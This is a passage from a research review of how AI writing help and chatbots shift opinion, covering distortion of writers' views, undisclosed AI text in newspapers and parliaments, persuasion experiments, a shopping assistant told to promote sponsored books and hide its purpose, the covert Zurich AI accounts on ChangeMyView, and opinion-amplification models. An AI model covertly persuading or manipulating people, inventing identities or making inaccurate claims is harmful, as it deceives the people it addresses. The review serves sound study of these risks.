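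Instructing the AI did little better. In another study, with 769 writers, Röttger and colleagues added 113 words to the model's instructions, explaining the problem and asking it to preserve the writer's position. The increase in apparent extremity fell from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference small enough to be due to chance. (Both figures are higher than in the main study because the AI worked only from lists of reasons, which had produced more exaggeration than complete paragraphs.)

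A filter worked better. The AI wrote several versions of each paragraph, and software chose the one that exaggerated least. To do this, the researchers trained two further models on the ratings from the main study. One predicted where readers would place an AI paragraph on a scale from 0, fully against the proposition, to 100, fully in favour. The other used the writer's list of reasons to predict where readers would place the paragraph she would have written herself. For each version, the software calculated

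d = |AI paragraph − 50| − |writer's own paragraph − 50|

Since 50 is neutral, d is positive if the AI's version is more extreme than the writer's and negative if it is more moderate. The software multiplied the size of d by 0.688 if d was positive and by 0.448 if it was negative, because more writers had objected to seeming extreme than to seeming moderate. It then picked the version with the lowest score.

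Suppose the writer's own paragraph would be at 70, and the AI produces versions at 85, 73 and 66. Their values of d are 15, 3 and −4, which give scores of 10.3, 2.1 and 1.8. The software picks the version at 66, even though the one at 73 is closer to her real position. The formula uses only distance from the middle, so it works only if the AI stays on the writer's side of the question.

The filter cut the increase in extremity by more than half, from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers also preferred the AI's paragraph less often, in 48.8 per cent of cases rather than 58.9. Readers tend to see extreme paragraphs as confident and clear, so choosing less extreme versions also removed about a quarter of the AI's gains in apparent confidence and clarity. Such a filter would make an assistant more faithful but less popular with customers, and Röttger and colleagues doubt that developers have much incentive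 to install one.

### Readers' trust and opinions

An inaccurate impression of a writer matters more if readers act on it. Röttger and colleagues had 802 people read paragraphs and decide how much of 20p to give each writer. They told the readers that the writer would receive three times the gift and could return some of it, so a larger gift indicated more trust. Readers gave AI-assisted writers 1.56p more on average than unassisted ones.

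In the last of the five studies, 7,996 people rated their agreement with a proposition on a 100-point scale before and after reading a paragraph about it. AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further towards the writer's position than paragraphs written without AI did.

Both advantages depended on how much the AI had changed readers' impressions in the main study. Where it had changed them little, AI-assisted writers received only 0.58p more, and their paragraphs had no detectable advantage in persuasion. Where it had changed them a lot, the writers received 2.49p more, and their paragraphs had a 2.87-point advantage in persuasion. Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that the effects come from distortion rather than from AI assistance as such.

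The AI changed weak writing most, so the high-distortion pairs probably compared its paragraphs with poorer human ones. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better writing rather than from a false impression of the writer. Separating the two explanations would take an experiment that changed how confident or extreme a paragraph sounded without changing its quality.

Readers gave their second opinion in the same session, so the study can't show whether they still held it a week later. They also knew nothing about the writers. People who have read the columnist for years already have a sense of how confident and moderate she usually is, which could weaken or strengthen the effect.

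### How much public writing involves AI

All these writers were paid participants in research. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) studied how often AI contributes to what trusted people publish. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, they ran 186,507 articles published by 1,528 American newspapers between June and September 2025 through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text. Pangram flagged 9.1 per cent as wholly or partly AI-generated. The rate was 9.3 per cent at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7 per cent at larger ones.

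At the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, the detector flagged 4.56 per cent of that summer's opinion pieces, compared with 0.71 per cent of other articles. Most writers of the flagged opinion pieces were occasional contributors such as politicians, executives and scientists. The rate for veteran columnists was below 0.5 per cent. Readers may trust a guest writer such as a senator or a Nobel laureate at least as much as a columnist.

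Readers seldom learn that a writer used AI. Russell and colleagues examined 200 articles flagged for AI use, each from a different newspaper, and found that 193 of the writers had disclosed nothing about AI.

Detectors make mistakes, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram. But false alarms are unlikely to explain the figures, because Pangram flagged only five of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when ChatGPT had only just become available. A bigger uncertainty is that most of the flagged opinion pieces mixed human and AI-generated text, and the detector can't tell whether the AI supplied the argument or polished a paragraph.

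Politicians' texts show a similar trend. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained a detector on older parliamentary documents and AI-generated counterparts. They applied it to written statements from the British parliament and motions from the Swedish one, up to April 2026, and found that undisclosed AI-generated text had risen steadily in both since 2022.

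*The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) counted unspaced em dashes, which often appear in AI-generated text, in US congressional press releases. The share of releases containing one rose from about 13 per cent to 24.8 per cent, and the mark's frequency more than doubled in 2025 after four stable years. Staff who arrived after the 2024 election could account for some of the change.

These counts show that AI-generated words reach the public under trusted names, sometimes through people who may not know they are passing them on. Russell and colleagues describe a report in the Calexico Chronicle, a Californian newspaper, about a grant for trees and shade at local schools. Pangram classed the article as human-written but flagged a quotation in it. The reporter had probably received the quotation already written, and may not have known that an AI had helped to write it. None of the counts shows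 that AI made a text lean to one side, or that anybody wanted it to.

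## How persuasive AI-supplied arguments are, and what a human source adds

AI-generated text published under a trusted person's name changes opinions only if readers find it convincing. In the largest experiments on this, people argue directly with a chatbot, and researchers measure how far their opinions move. These experiments test the arguments an AI could supply, without the effect of a trusted messenger. Other experiments keep the words the same and change the apparent speaker, which gives some idea of what the messenger adds.

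### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political positions with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model meant to persuade them of it, and rated it again. They needed only two exchanges to be paid, but the average conversation had seven and lasted nine minutes. The researchers compared participants' final ratings with those of a control group that no model had tried to persuade.

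The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted people's views by 11.8 points on average. In a direct comparison, it was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, which is apparently the same size. The two versions differ in post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on a large body of text. Size mattered less, as the researchers estimate that using ten times as much computing power in the initial training adds only 1.6 points.

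They also post-trained models to persuade. Using 56,283 conversations, they trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies, and the second model chose one. In two open models, which anyone can download and modify, this added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3. It made the smaller one at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts varied less. An operator with modest resources could therefore have matched some of the large developers' products of the time.

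Tailoring AI arguments to each listener, a common worry, added only 0.4 points to their effect on average and never more than one point, even when the researchers gave the AI people's starting opinions, their reasons, and details such as age and party. This matters for influence through intermediaries because, on this evidence, a columnist who writes one text for forty thousand people would lose very little by not tailoring it to each of them.

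Instructions made a bigger difference. A model told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws people out about their experiences, both did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of 0.3 points. The number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between all conditions, and 75 per cent among commercial models.

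The models became less accurate as they made more claims. A fact-checking model rated 81 per cent of the 466,769 claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on information, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers also estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or by 26.1 if they had initially disagreed. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate.

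The inaccurate claims look like a by-product of this approach rather than the reason it works. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. If the columnist received those 22.5 claims and removed every false one, she would still have nearly sixteen, all supporting the same side.

### An AI against debating champions

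A shift of 12 points is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled person could achieve in the same conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI models with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

The researchers recruited skilled human persuaders and gave them reason to try hard. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy positions that everyone would argue for, and each was paid to spend about eight hours researching them. The canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The best performers among the debaters, canvassers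 and tournament winners could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in listeners' opinions (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, not selected for skill | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Even the best of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies had an estimated effect of only 9.9 points, four points below the AI. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

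The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the strongest human group disappeared. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and people rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less.

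The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners felt the persuader had lied or made things up. A messenger who checks facts could therefore catch false claims that readers seem unable to catch themselves.

In a final experiment, the AI competed with 18 canvassers from the same firm, which had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6p and the AI increased it by 21.3p. The sums are small, but they measure behaviour rather than just stated opinion.

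### Covert persuasion in a shop and on a forum

A covert operator needs influence that people don't notice, but making influence subtle may weaken it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested this in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* with 2,012 regular readers of e-books. Each reader chose a book to receive from a real catalogue in which the researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. Some readers used a search page, and the others talked to a shopping assistant built on one of five leading models.

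Afterwards the readers said whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, towards which books. The detection score in the table is the percentage of named books that were sponsored. Readers who noticed nothing scored zero.

| How readers chose | Chose a sponsored book (%) | Detection score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4 | 2.9 |
| Assistant that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8 | 3.6 |
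| Assistant told to promote sponsored books | 61.2 | 17.9 |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5 | 35.1 |
| The same, without labels and told to hide its purpose | 40.7 | 9.5 |

A reader choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time. Telling the assistant to hide its purpose therefore removed about half of its advantage over chance, but readers still picked sponsored books twice as often as they would have at random, and only 14.6 per cent of them noticed any bias.

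The assistant lost less influence when it was open about its persuasion than when it concealed it. The drop from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent when readers saw a warning and labels was small enough to be due to chance, so most of the influence didn't depend on hiding the persuasion from readers. When Salvi and colleagues revealed at the end which books were sponsored and again offered a dollar instead, about 5 per cent of readers in the persuasion groups gave up a book they had first decided to keep. But many people hardly mind which of several suitable books they read, and they may defend a political opinion more strongly.

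The best-known trial of covert AI on real opinions took place on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post a view and invite others to change it. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes how University of Zurich researchers ran 34 AI accounts there from November 2024 to March 2025, posting more than 1,500 comments without disclosing that AI had written them. For each post, the system generated sixteen replies, used a language model to pick the best one, and published it after a random delay. Some replies drew on other models' guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on that person's earlier posts.

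By Jaidka and Ahmed's own timeline, the experiment had finished before the ethical backlash, although they say it was halted after it. The researchers informed the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, and the moderators told users on 26 April. People objected to the secret automation, the invented identities and the profiling without consent. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the researchers' actions "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The draft paper was taken out of circulation, and the study's leader received a formal warning.

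The moderators later released the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to classify 1,532 of them. About 65 per cent appealed to first-hand experience, 75 per cent cited an outside authority such as research or a law, and 4 per cent claimed formal credentials. The commenter claimed an identity in 43 per cent. One, for example, claimed to work in technology and to have met construction workers who could explain social problems better than most political analysts.

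By contrast, earlier studies found that most human counter-arguments on the forum made no claim to authority. But Jaidka and Ahmed didn't compare the AI comments with human ones from the same threads, so differences in subject may explain part of the contrast.

ChangeMyView users can award a "delta" to a comment that changed their view, and the AI accounts reportedly received between six and twelve each. This is weak evidence of persuasion, because deltas are self-reported and people who post on the forum have asked for opposing arguments. Forum members also doubted whether the researchers could know that everyone who replied was human. The released archive doesn't identify which model or method produced each comment, so it can't be used to check whether the personal profiling helped.

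### Does it matter who seems to be speaking?

Unlike the ChangeMyView accounts, which had to invent the experience they claimed, the columnist has real standing. Experiments test the simplest version of this difference by putting different labels on the same text to see whether people resist an argument when they think it came from a machine.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had people read messages about public policies. Some saw a label attributing the message to an AI, some saw a label attributing it to a human, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average. Of those who saw a label, 94.6 per cent believed it, yet the labels had no significant effect on people's opinions of the policy, how accurate they judged the message to be, or their willingness to share it. This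 held regardless of party, education, age or experience with AI.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues found the same in conversation. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), an AI argued with 955 people against conspiracy theories and other poorly founded beliefs. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI tool and others they were talking to a human expert. Confidence in the beliefs fell in every group, with no significant difference between groups.

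*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, reports contrary results. In experiments by Teigen and colleagues, people judged arguments labeled as coming from an AI less persuasive than identical ones labeled as coming from a human, especially if the supposed human was an expert. Karinshak and colleagues found that people liked vaccine messages less when the label named an AI instead of a body such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In research by Böhm and colleagues, people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought its source less competent, but they rated the advice itself just as highly and were just as willing to use or share it.

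These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Teigen and Karinshak asked people what they thought of a message, while Gallegos and Boissin measured whether people changed their minds. A reader can dislike the idea of an AI author, rate its argument lower and still agree with it more than before. If so, an operator gains little persuasive force by hiding that a machine wrote the text.

These experiments also used source labels, which are a weak substitute for a messenger the audience has read or watched for years. The two-step flow theory depends on such relationships, but research on political messages is divided about how much they matter. The levers study by Hackenburg and colleagues cites two relevant papers. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck analyzed 59 experiments and found that political advertisements have small effects whoever the sender is. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found that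 partisans remained just as receptive to a message when their own party's leader took the opposite side.

However, a study of people texting their friends before the 2018 American midterm elections suggests that a relationship can make a message unusually effective. The study measured whether the friends voted, not what they believed. Hackenburg and colleagues mention it as a reason for caution about their own contest, in which every persuader was a stranger. An AI that outperforms strangers might not outperform someone the listener knows and trusts.

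### What survives when a person passes the argument on

An unwitting intermediary delivers the AI's argument to people who trust them. When a columnist rewrites the argument, most of its persuasive force should survive if that force comes from facts and reasons, but much of it would be lost if it comes from the AI answering each doubt as it arises. None of the experiments described so far in this section had people pass an AI's arguments on to an audience that trusted them, so any estimate of how much force survives has to rely on less direct evidence.

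The levers study compared a 200-word message with a conversation for each of two models. GPT-4o's message moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved people by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5 the figures were 6.9 and 3.6. In both cases the message had about two-thirds of the effect of the conversation. The exchange of views may not account for all of the remaining third, since a conversation usually contains more words and claims than a 200-word message.

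Other work also suggests that the content of AI-supplied arguments is what makes them persuasive. ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, cites a 2025 study by Costello and colleagues which found that an AI's success in talking people out of conspiracy theories depended mainly on the facts it supplied. The experiment by Boissin and colleagues suggests that those facts work equally well when people think they come from a human expert. Paragraphs written with AI help also persuaded readers more than those written without it, even though readers thought both were a person's own work.

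The nearest thing to a test of relaying involved the debaters. After losing to the AI, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching and became the strongest human group in the contest. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They then argued the same positions with new people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the debaters made about 54 per cent more checkable claims after coaching, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could easily have been chance.

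The debaters worked under conditions that a columnist doesn't face, so their discouraging results may understate how well people can spread an AI's arguments. They had to compose each reply while a stranger waited, and the software prevented them from pasting in text. Even after coaching, they made only four or five checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the AI at full speed. A columnist has a day to write and can copy as much as she likes, so slow typing would hardly limit her.

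The debaters' results also hint that people persuade more with each claim. An AI at human speed made about twelve claims per conversation but was only as persuasive as coached debaters who made fewer than half as many. People may choose their claims better, or listeners may respond to something that a count of claims doesn't capture, but the experiment wasn't designed to test these explanations.

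In print, though, an AI loses the advantage of speed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) summarises experiments in which people read fixed texts. In one, with 8,221 participants, AI-generated propaganda raised agreement by 21.2 points, and real covert propaganda written by humans raised it by 23. In another, with 25,982 participants, AI messages on policy moved opinions by 9 points and human ones by 8. A lobby that feeds arguments to columnists would therefore gain little persuasive force by using an AI instead of a competent press officer, but it would save money and could prepare a different, well-researched briefing for every columnist in the country.

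How much a briefing persuades readers also depends on what the columnist does with it. She may cut most of the claims to fit her space, add a doubt of her own, or tell a story about her street that persuades them more than a statistic would. To measure this, researchers would have to give writers AI-supplied or human-supplied briefings, let them write for their usual readers, and record how those readers' opinions changed.

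### Payment, attention and time

Everyone in the experiments that measured changes of opinion had agreed to take part. In the contest with the debaters, participants earned about £12 an hour and spent a median of 14 minutes in conversation, whereas a newspaper reader can stop after one sentence. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the participants' sustained attention is hard to reproduce elsewhere, and that people who would never sign up for a study might respond differently.

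Bengio and colleagues find little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or effective in the real world, and they give several reasons why it might be harder outside the laboratory. Distributing a text often costs more than generating it. Being wrong matters more in life than in a survey, so people may be slower to change their minds. People may also hear opposing views, which can limit the effect of any one source.

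A human intermediary removes the first of these obstacles, which may be her largest contribution. The number of people who see a message varies far more than its power to persuade each of them. If a column moved each of its forty thousand readers by one point, the total shift would equal that of about 3,100 conversations with the AI that beat the debaters. The columnist also doesn't have to pay her readers, and some of them give her the kind of attention that researchers have to pay participants for.

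Most of the measured effect fades. In the levers study, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. The contest with the debaters had a follow-up in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among participants who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect, originally 7.3 points, was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new decision about giving to Save the Children, four and a half months after the first.

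Each of these figures measures the effect that remains after a brief encounter. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect. The same uncertainty applies to a columnist whose assistant favors the same side every week, because her readers would meet the argument again before the effect of the last column had worn off.

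## How small biases add up across a social network

A columnist's readers also write posts and comments, often with help from an AI assistant. If their assistants all lean the same way, each post will pass on a slight lean to other readers, and an AI may edit those readers' replies too. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) measured how nine language models lean when they edit people's posts, then used a mathematical model to estimate how such edits could affect opinion across a network.

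### Which way the edits lean

Röttger and colleagues had found that AI help exaggerates writers' views on either side of an issue. Tsirtsis and colleagues looked instead for directional bias, a consistent shift towards one side. They collected Twitter posts and single-sentence arguments from the web on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, nuclear energy and school uniforms. They then told language models to improve the posts and turn the arguments into posts, while keeping the user's voice and meaning.

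To score the texts, the researchers used software that represents each text as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each topic they averaged the numbers for texts that people had labelled "in favour", and did the same for those labelled "against". A new text's score depends on which average it is closer to, and runs from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The final score combines five such programs, with more weight on the more accurate ones. The bias of an edit is

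β = y − x

where x is the score of the original and y the score of the edited version. One user, for example, joked that wanting a better world for everyone apparently made her ugly, and added the hashtag "feminist". Her post scored 0.704. A version by Meta's Llama 3.1, in which she was "unapologetically beautiful", scored 0.965, so β was 0.261.

A small version of Google's Gemma 3 shifted posts towards "in favour" on five of the six Twitter topics (abortion, feminism, climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump) and towards "against" on the sixth, atheism. The other language models showed broadly similar patterns, though the bias was too small to detect for a few combinations of model and topic.

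These averages leave out edits that reversed the writer's position, since few people would knowingly post one. Reversals were common on some topics. By the software's scoring, Gemma turned 61 per cent of posts against feminism into posts in favour of it, but reversed fewer than 1 per cent of posts in favour. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 19 per cent and just under 1 per cent. Gemma also reversed 22 per cent of the arguments for the death penalty but hardly any of those against it. Some reversals happened because the models missed sarcasm. A user who thought climate change was a hoax mocked the news that ice was cracking in summer, and another model rewrote the post as a sincere call for climate action.

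Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked the language models to write their own statements on each topic. The opinions in these statements correlated with the bias of the models' edits at 0.41, so they account for only about a sixth of the variation in that bias. The edits tended to push posts against atheism, for example, even though the models' own statements were favourable to it.

In the published examples, the edits often made posts more uplifting, which suits a prayer better than a joke about religion. That may explain the bias, but nobody has tested this. One user argued that God is impossible because miracles are impossible, and Llama rewrote this to say that people limit God's power by calling miracles impossible. A developer who tested a model only by asking for its opinions would not find this bias.

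No human readers judged the edited posts, and the scoring software makes mistakes. It agreed with human labels on about 87 per cent of the Twitter posts and 90 per cent of the arguments. But when the researchers told Gemma to support conservative or liberal views, the scores moved in the expected directions, so they probably reflect real differences in the text.

### Why a repeated nudge grows

Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a 1990 model by the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen to estimate what happens when people keep reading one another's edited posts. Other researchers have since tested the original model in experiments with people.

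Everyone in the model starts with an opinion between 0 and 1. In each round, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of that initial opinion and the opinions she sees other people express:

xᵢ(t+1) = λ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t))

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion after round t. Her stubbornness, λ (lambda), is the weight she gives to her initial opinion. Wᵢⱼ is the share of her attention that goes to person j, and her shares add up to 1. The function f is the change that the AI makes to an opinion before she sees it. In its simplest form,

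f(x) = m x + (1 − m) v

where v is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion that its edits leave unchanged, and m is the weight that the writer's own opinion keeps. Without AI, f(x) is simply x.

Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, with λ = 0.2, m = 0.9 and v = 0.8. An edit turns an opinion of 0.50 into 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.53. After reading such posts, people move to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.53, or 0.524. They then write posts that express 0.524, which the AI edits to about 0.552, and their readers move to 0.541. The steps get smaller because people's initial opinions pull harder the further they move. Opinions stop changing when

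x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.08)

which gives x = 0.164 ÷ 0.28, or about 0.586. The total shift of 0.086 is nearly three times the 0.03 produced by a single edit.

Multiplying out the weights shows where the extra shift comes from. In each round, a person gives 20 per cent of the weight to her initial opinion, 72 per cent to what other people really think, and 8 per cent to the AI's neutral point. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" whose opinion never changes. The visible neighbours have no independent effect in this example, because their opinions are mixtures of the same two values, 0.5 and 0.8. The final opinion therefore combines the initial opinion and the AI's neutral point in the ratio 20 to 8, which gives the AI 29 per cent of the weight in the outcome, compared with 8 per cent in each round.

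If everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others, the final shift in average opinion equals the average shift from a single edit multiplied by

(1 − λ) ÷ [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

The amplification factor is 2.86 in the example. If people gave their initial opinions more than about 47 per cent of the weight, it would fall below 1 and the network would dampen the bias instead of amplifying it.

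Gentler edits have a larger multiplier. With m = 0.99, a single edit would shift an opinion of 0.5 by only 0.003, which a writer would hardly notice, but the final shift would be 3.8 times as large. With m = 0.5, a single edit would shift the same opinion by 0.15, and the final shift would be only 1.3 times as large. The heavier edits would still produce a larger final shift.

All this growth depends on the AI editing posts in every round. If it edited posts only in the first round, opinions would rise to 0.524 and then drift back towards 0.5, losing a fifth of the remaining shift each round.

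*Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, 2026) found similar fading in chains of three AI agents that judged whether voters should recall Taiwanese politicians. The first agent read ten real social media comments, most of them in favour of recall, and its judgement moved 0.171 towards recall on a scale from −1 to 1. It passed its judgement and reasons to a second agent, which passed its own to a third. The shift fell to 0.105 in the second agent and 0.078 in the third, apparently because the later agents partly returned to what their own evidence supported. More of the shift remained when every agent could read the comments.

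*Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) instead reports that AI agents' opinions and language became more aligned with the bias over time in simulations where every agent could talk to every other. Neither experiment involved people, but both results are consistent with the arithmetic. Influence tends to fade as others pass it on, but it can build up if it enters again at every exchange.

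### When only some people use AI

Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on part of the real Twitter network, with 81,306 users and about 1.8 million follower links. They replaced the simple formula for f with curves fitted to Gemma's actual edits. A fixed share of users had the AI edit everything they posted, and the rest never used it.

In the main simulation on abortion, most people began on the "against" side. As the share of AI users rose, average opinion moved further in favour, which was the direction Gemma's edits leaned. With 60 per cent of people using AI, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times as large as the average bias of one round of edits. It was greatest when people were easily swayed and opinion was almost evenly divided, with the AI favouring the slightly smaller side. The 8.9 figure is the highest ratio across many settings, and a ratio can be large because one round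 of edits had little effect. Simulations on Facebook and Google Plus networks gave similar results.

People who never use AI are affected too, because they read posts by people who do. In the worked example, if AI users wrote 60 per cent of what everyone reads, all opinions would settle at about 0.558. Users' and non-users' opinions would both move by about two-thirds of the full shift.

It is hard to say how close real platforms are to these levels of use. Pangram, an AI-detection company, estimates that 41 per cent of long public posts on LinkedIn from April to June 2026 were entirely AI-generated (Tubefilter, 2026). That figure excludes posts that an AI only polished, and it may include automated posts that don't express any person's opinion. The role of platforms' own tools can also change quickly. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*, reports that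 LinkedIn is replacing its "enhance your post" tool with a proofreader meant to preserve the user's voice. Users can still paste their drafts into a chatbot.

No one has yet measured this kind of amplification on a real platform, and the model leaves out several things that could limit it. Ties between people are fixed, so nobody unfollows a friend whose posts annoy them. People always move towards what they read, so they never react against a view they dislike or a post that sounds machine-written. The model also has no outside corrections, such as news reports or fact-checks. When Tsirtsis and colleagues let people's stubbornness and use of AI change over time, average opinion still shifted in the direction of the AI's bias.

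The model also includes only one AI. If half the people in the example used an assistant with a neutral point of 0.8 and half one with a neutral point of 0.2, the two biases would cancel out. For now that seems unlikely on many topics, because language models from different companies mostly lean the same way. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that this may be because developers train them on much of the same internet text.

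### One line in X's instructions

An AI can also change how people understand a post after its author has published it. X, formerly Twitter, has a feature called "Explain this post", in which the AI model Grok adds context for the reader. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated the feature from the instructions X published and used it to explain 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. Grok produced three one-sentence claims about each post in each of five runs, for a total of 1,170 claims. The researchers had another AI model, GPT-5.4, classify each claim as for, against or neutral.

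Grok's claims supported the position of pro-choice posts 35 per cent of the time and opposed it 10 per cent of the time, compared with more than half and only 4 per cent for pro-life posts. After accounting for repeated measurements of the same posts, the researchers estimated that Grok's claims were 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a plausible range of 9 to 38 points.

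The posts might have caused this gap, for instance if the pro-life ones mentioned more facts that Grok could confirm. To check, the researchers removed each of X's four content guidelines in turn and had Grok explain the same posts again. One guideline was to provide "truthful and based insights", challenging mainstream narratives if necessary while remaining objective. ("Based" is internet slang for unafraid to hold unpopular opinions.) Including this guideline widened the gap by about 20 points, and without it the researchers could not detect a gap.

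The guideline pushed Grok's explanations towards the pro-life side, whereas the editing assistants had pushed posts about abortion the other way. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, and the audit can't show whether anyone at X expected this effect. The University of Oxford (2026), where most of the researchers work, describes the result as an example of how a small platform decision can shape an AI's influence on public discourse. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that current European rules would prevent such a bias.

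In the opinion model, a platform that rewrites such an instruction changes f for everyone who uses the feature. The audit is a narrow test of that idea because it covered one topic, used posts from 2016, and did not measure whether Grok's explanations changed anyone's mind.

### A few prominent messengers or many ordinary ones

A lobby can't rewrite X's instructions, so it has to choose which people to influence. The two-step flow theory suggests looking for opinion leaders. *Social Structure and Opinion Formation*, a theoretical paper, supports this approach. It predicts that a relatively small number of well-connected people can have a larger effect on opinion than people with few connections.

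Watts and Dodds (2007), in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, used computer simulations to test whether "influentials", defined as the 10 per cent of people who directly influence the most others, drive large changes. In their basic model, 10,000 people choose between two options, A and B. Everyone starts with A, and each person switches to B once a large enough share of the people who influence them have switched. That threshold averages 18 per cent. They made one person switch and counted how many others followed, directly or through a chain.

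Whether a large cascade could happen depended mainly on the network. A change could not travel far if people had too few connections, but if they had too many, a single friend who switched was too small a share of their friends to persuade them. Between these extremes, almost anyone could start a large cascade. For example, when an average person influenced three others and an influential person about six, cascades started by influential people were barely larger than other cascades.

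The large cascades depended on a critical mass of easily influenced people, who switch as soon as one of their contacts does. Watts and Dodds compare the process to a forest fire, whose size depends on wind, heat and dry wood rather than on anything special about the spark.

They also tried giving a few people far greater reach, so that the most influential person influenced 119 others instead of 12. Under some conditions, influentials then set off cascades more than ten times as large as those set off by average people. But cascades were less successful overall, because the easily influenced people who had to spread them reached fewer others.

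Later work mostly supports the emphasis on receptive people. *Ex ante prediction of cascade sizes on networks of agents facing binary outcomes* (2011) found that the number of easily influenced people next to the starting points helped predict a cascade's size in every network it simulated. *The role of hidden influentials in the diffusion of online information cascades* (2013) found that people with a relatively modest number of connections could together turn a local online cascade into a global one. By contrast, *Cascade-driven opinion dynamics on social networks* (2025) added content sharing to the Friedkin-Johnsen model and found that well-connected people gained influence when content circulated freely.

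The columnist falls outside the main dispute because Watts and Dodds studied personal influence and deliberately left out newspaper columnists, bloggers and media personalities. She reaches forty thousand people at once, so she can affect many of them even without a cascade. Whether her argument spreads beyond them may depend on how many of them are easily influenced and whom they know.

The Friedkin-Johnsen model can represent the columnist as someone who gets an unusually large share of everyone's attention. Suppose people give her 10 per cent of the attention they give to others, and only she uses the biased assistant. With the other numbers from the worked example unchanged, public opinion settles at about 0.511. If there is no columnist and a tenth of ordinary people use the assistant instead, it settles at about 0.512. In this model, it makes little difference whether the AI edits one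 prominent person's words or many ordinary people's, if they get the same total attention from the public. A lobby would probably find it easier to reach one columnist than a tenth of the public, but a company whose assistant is already used by millions of people doesn't need to reach her.

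## Influence operations that used AI and people who did not know

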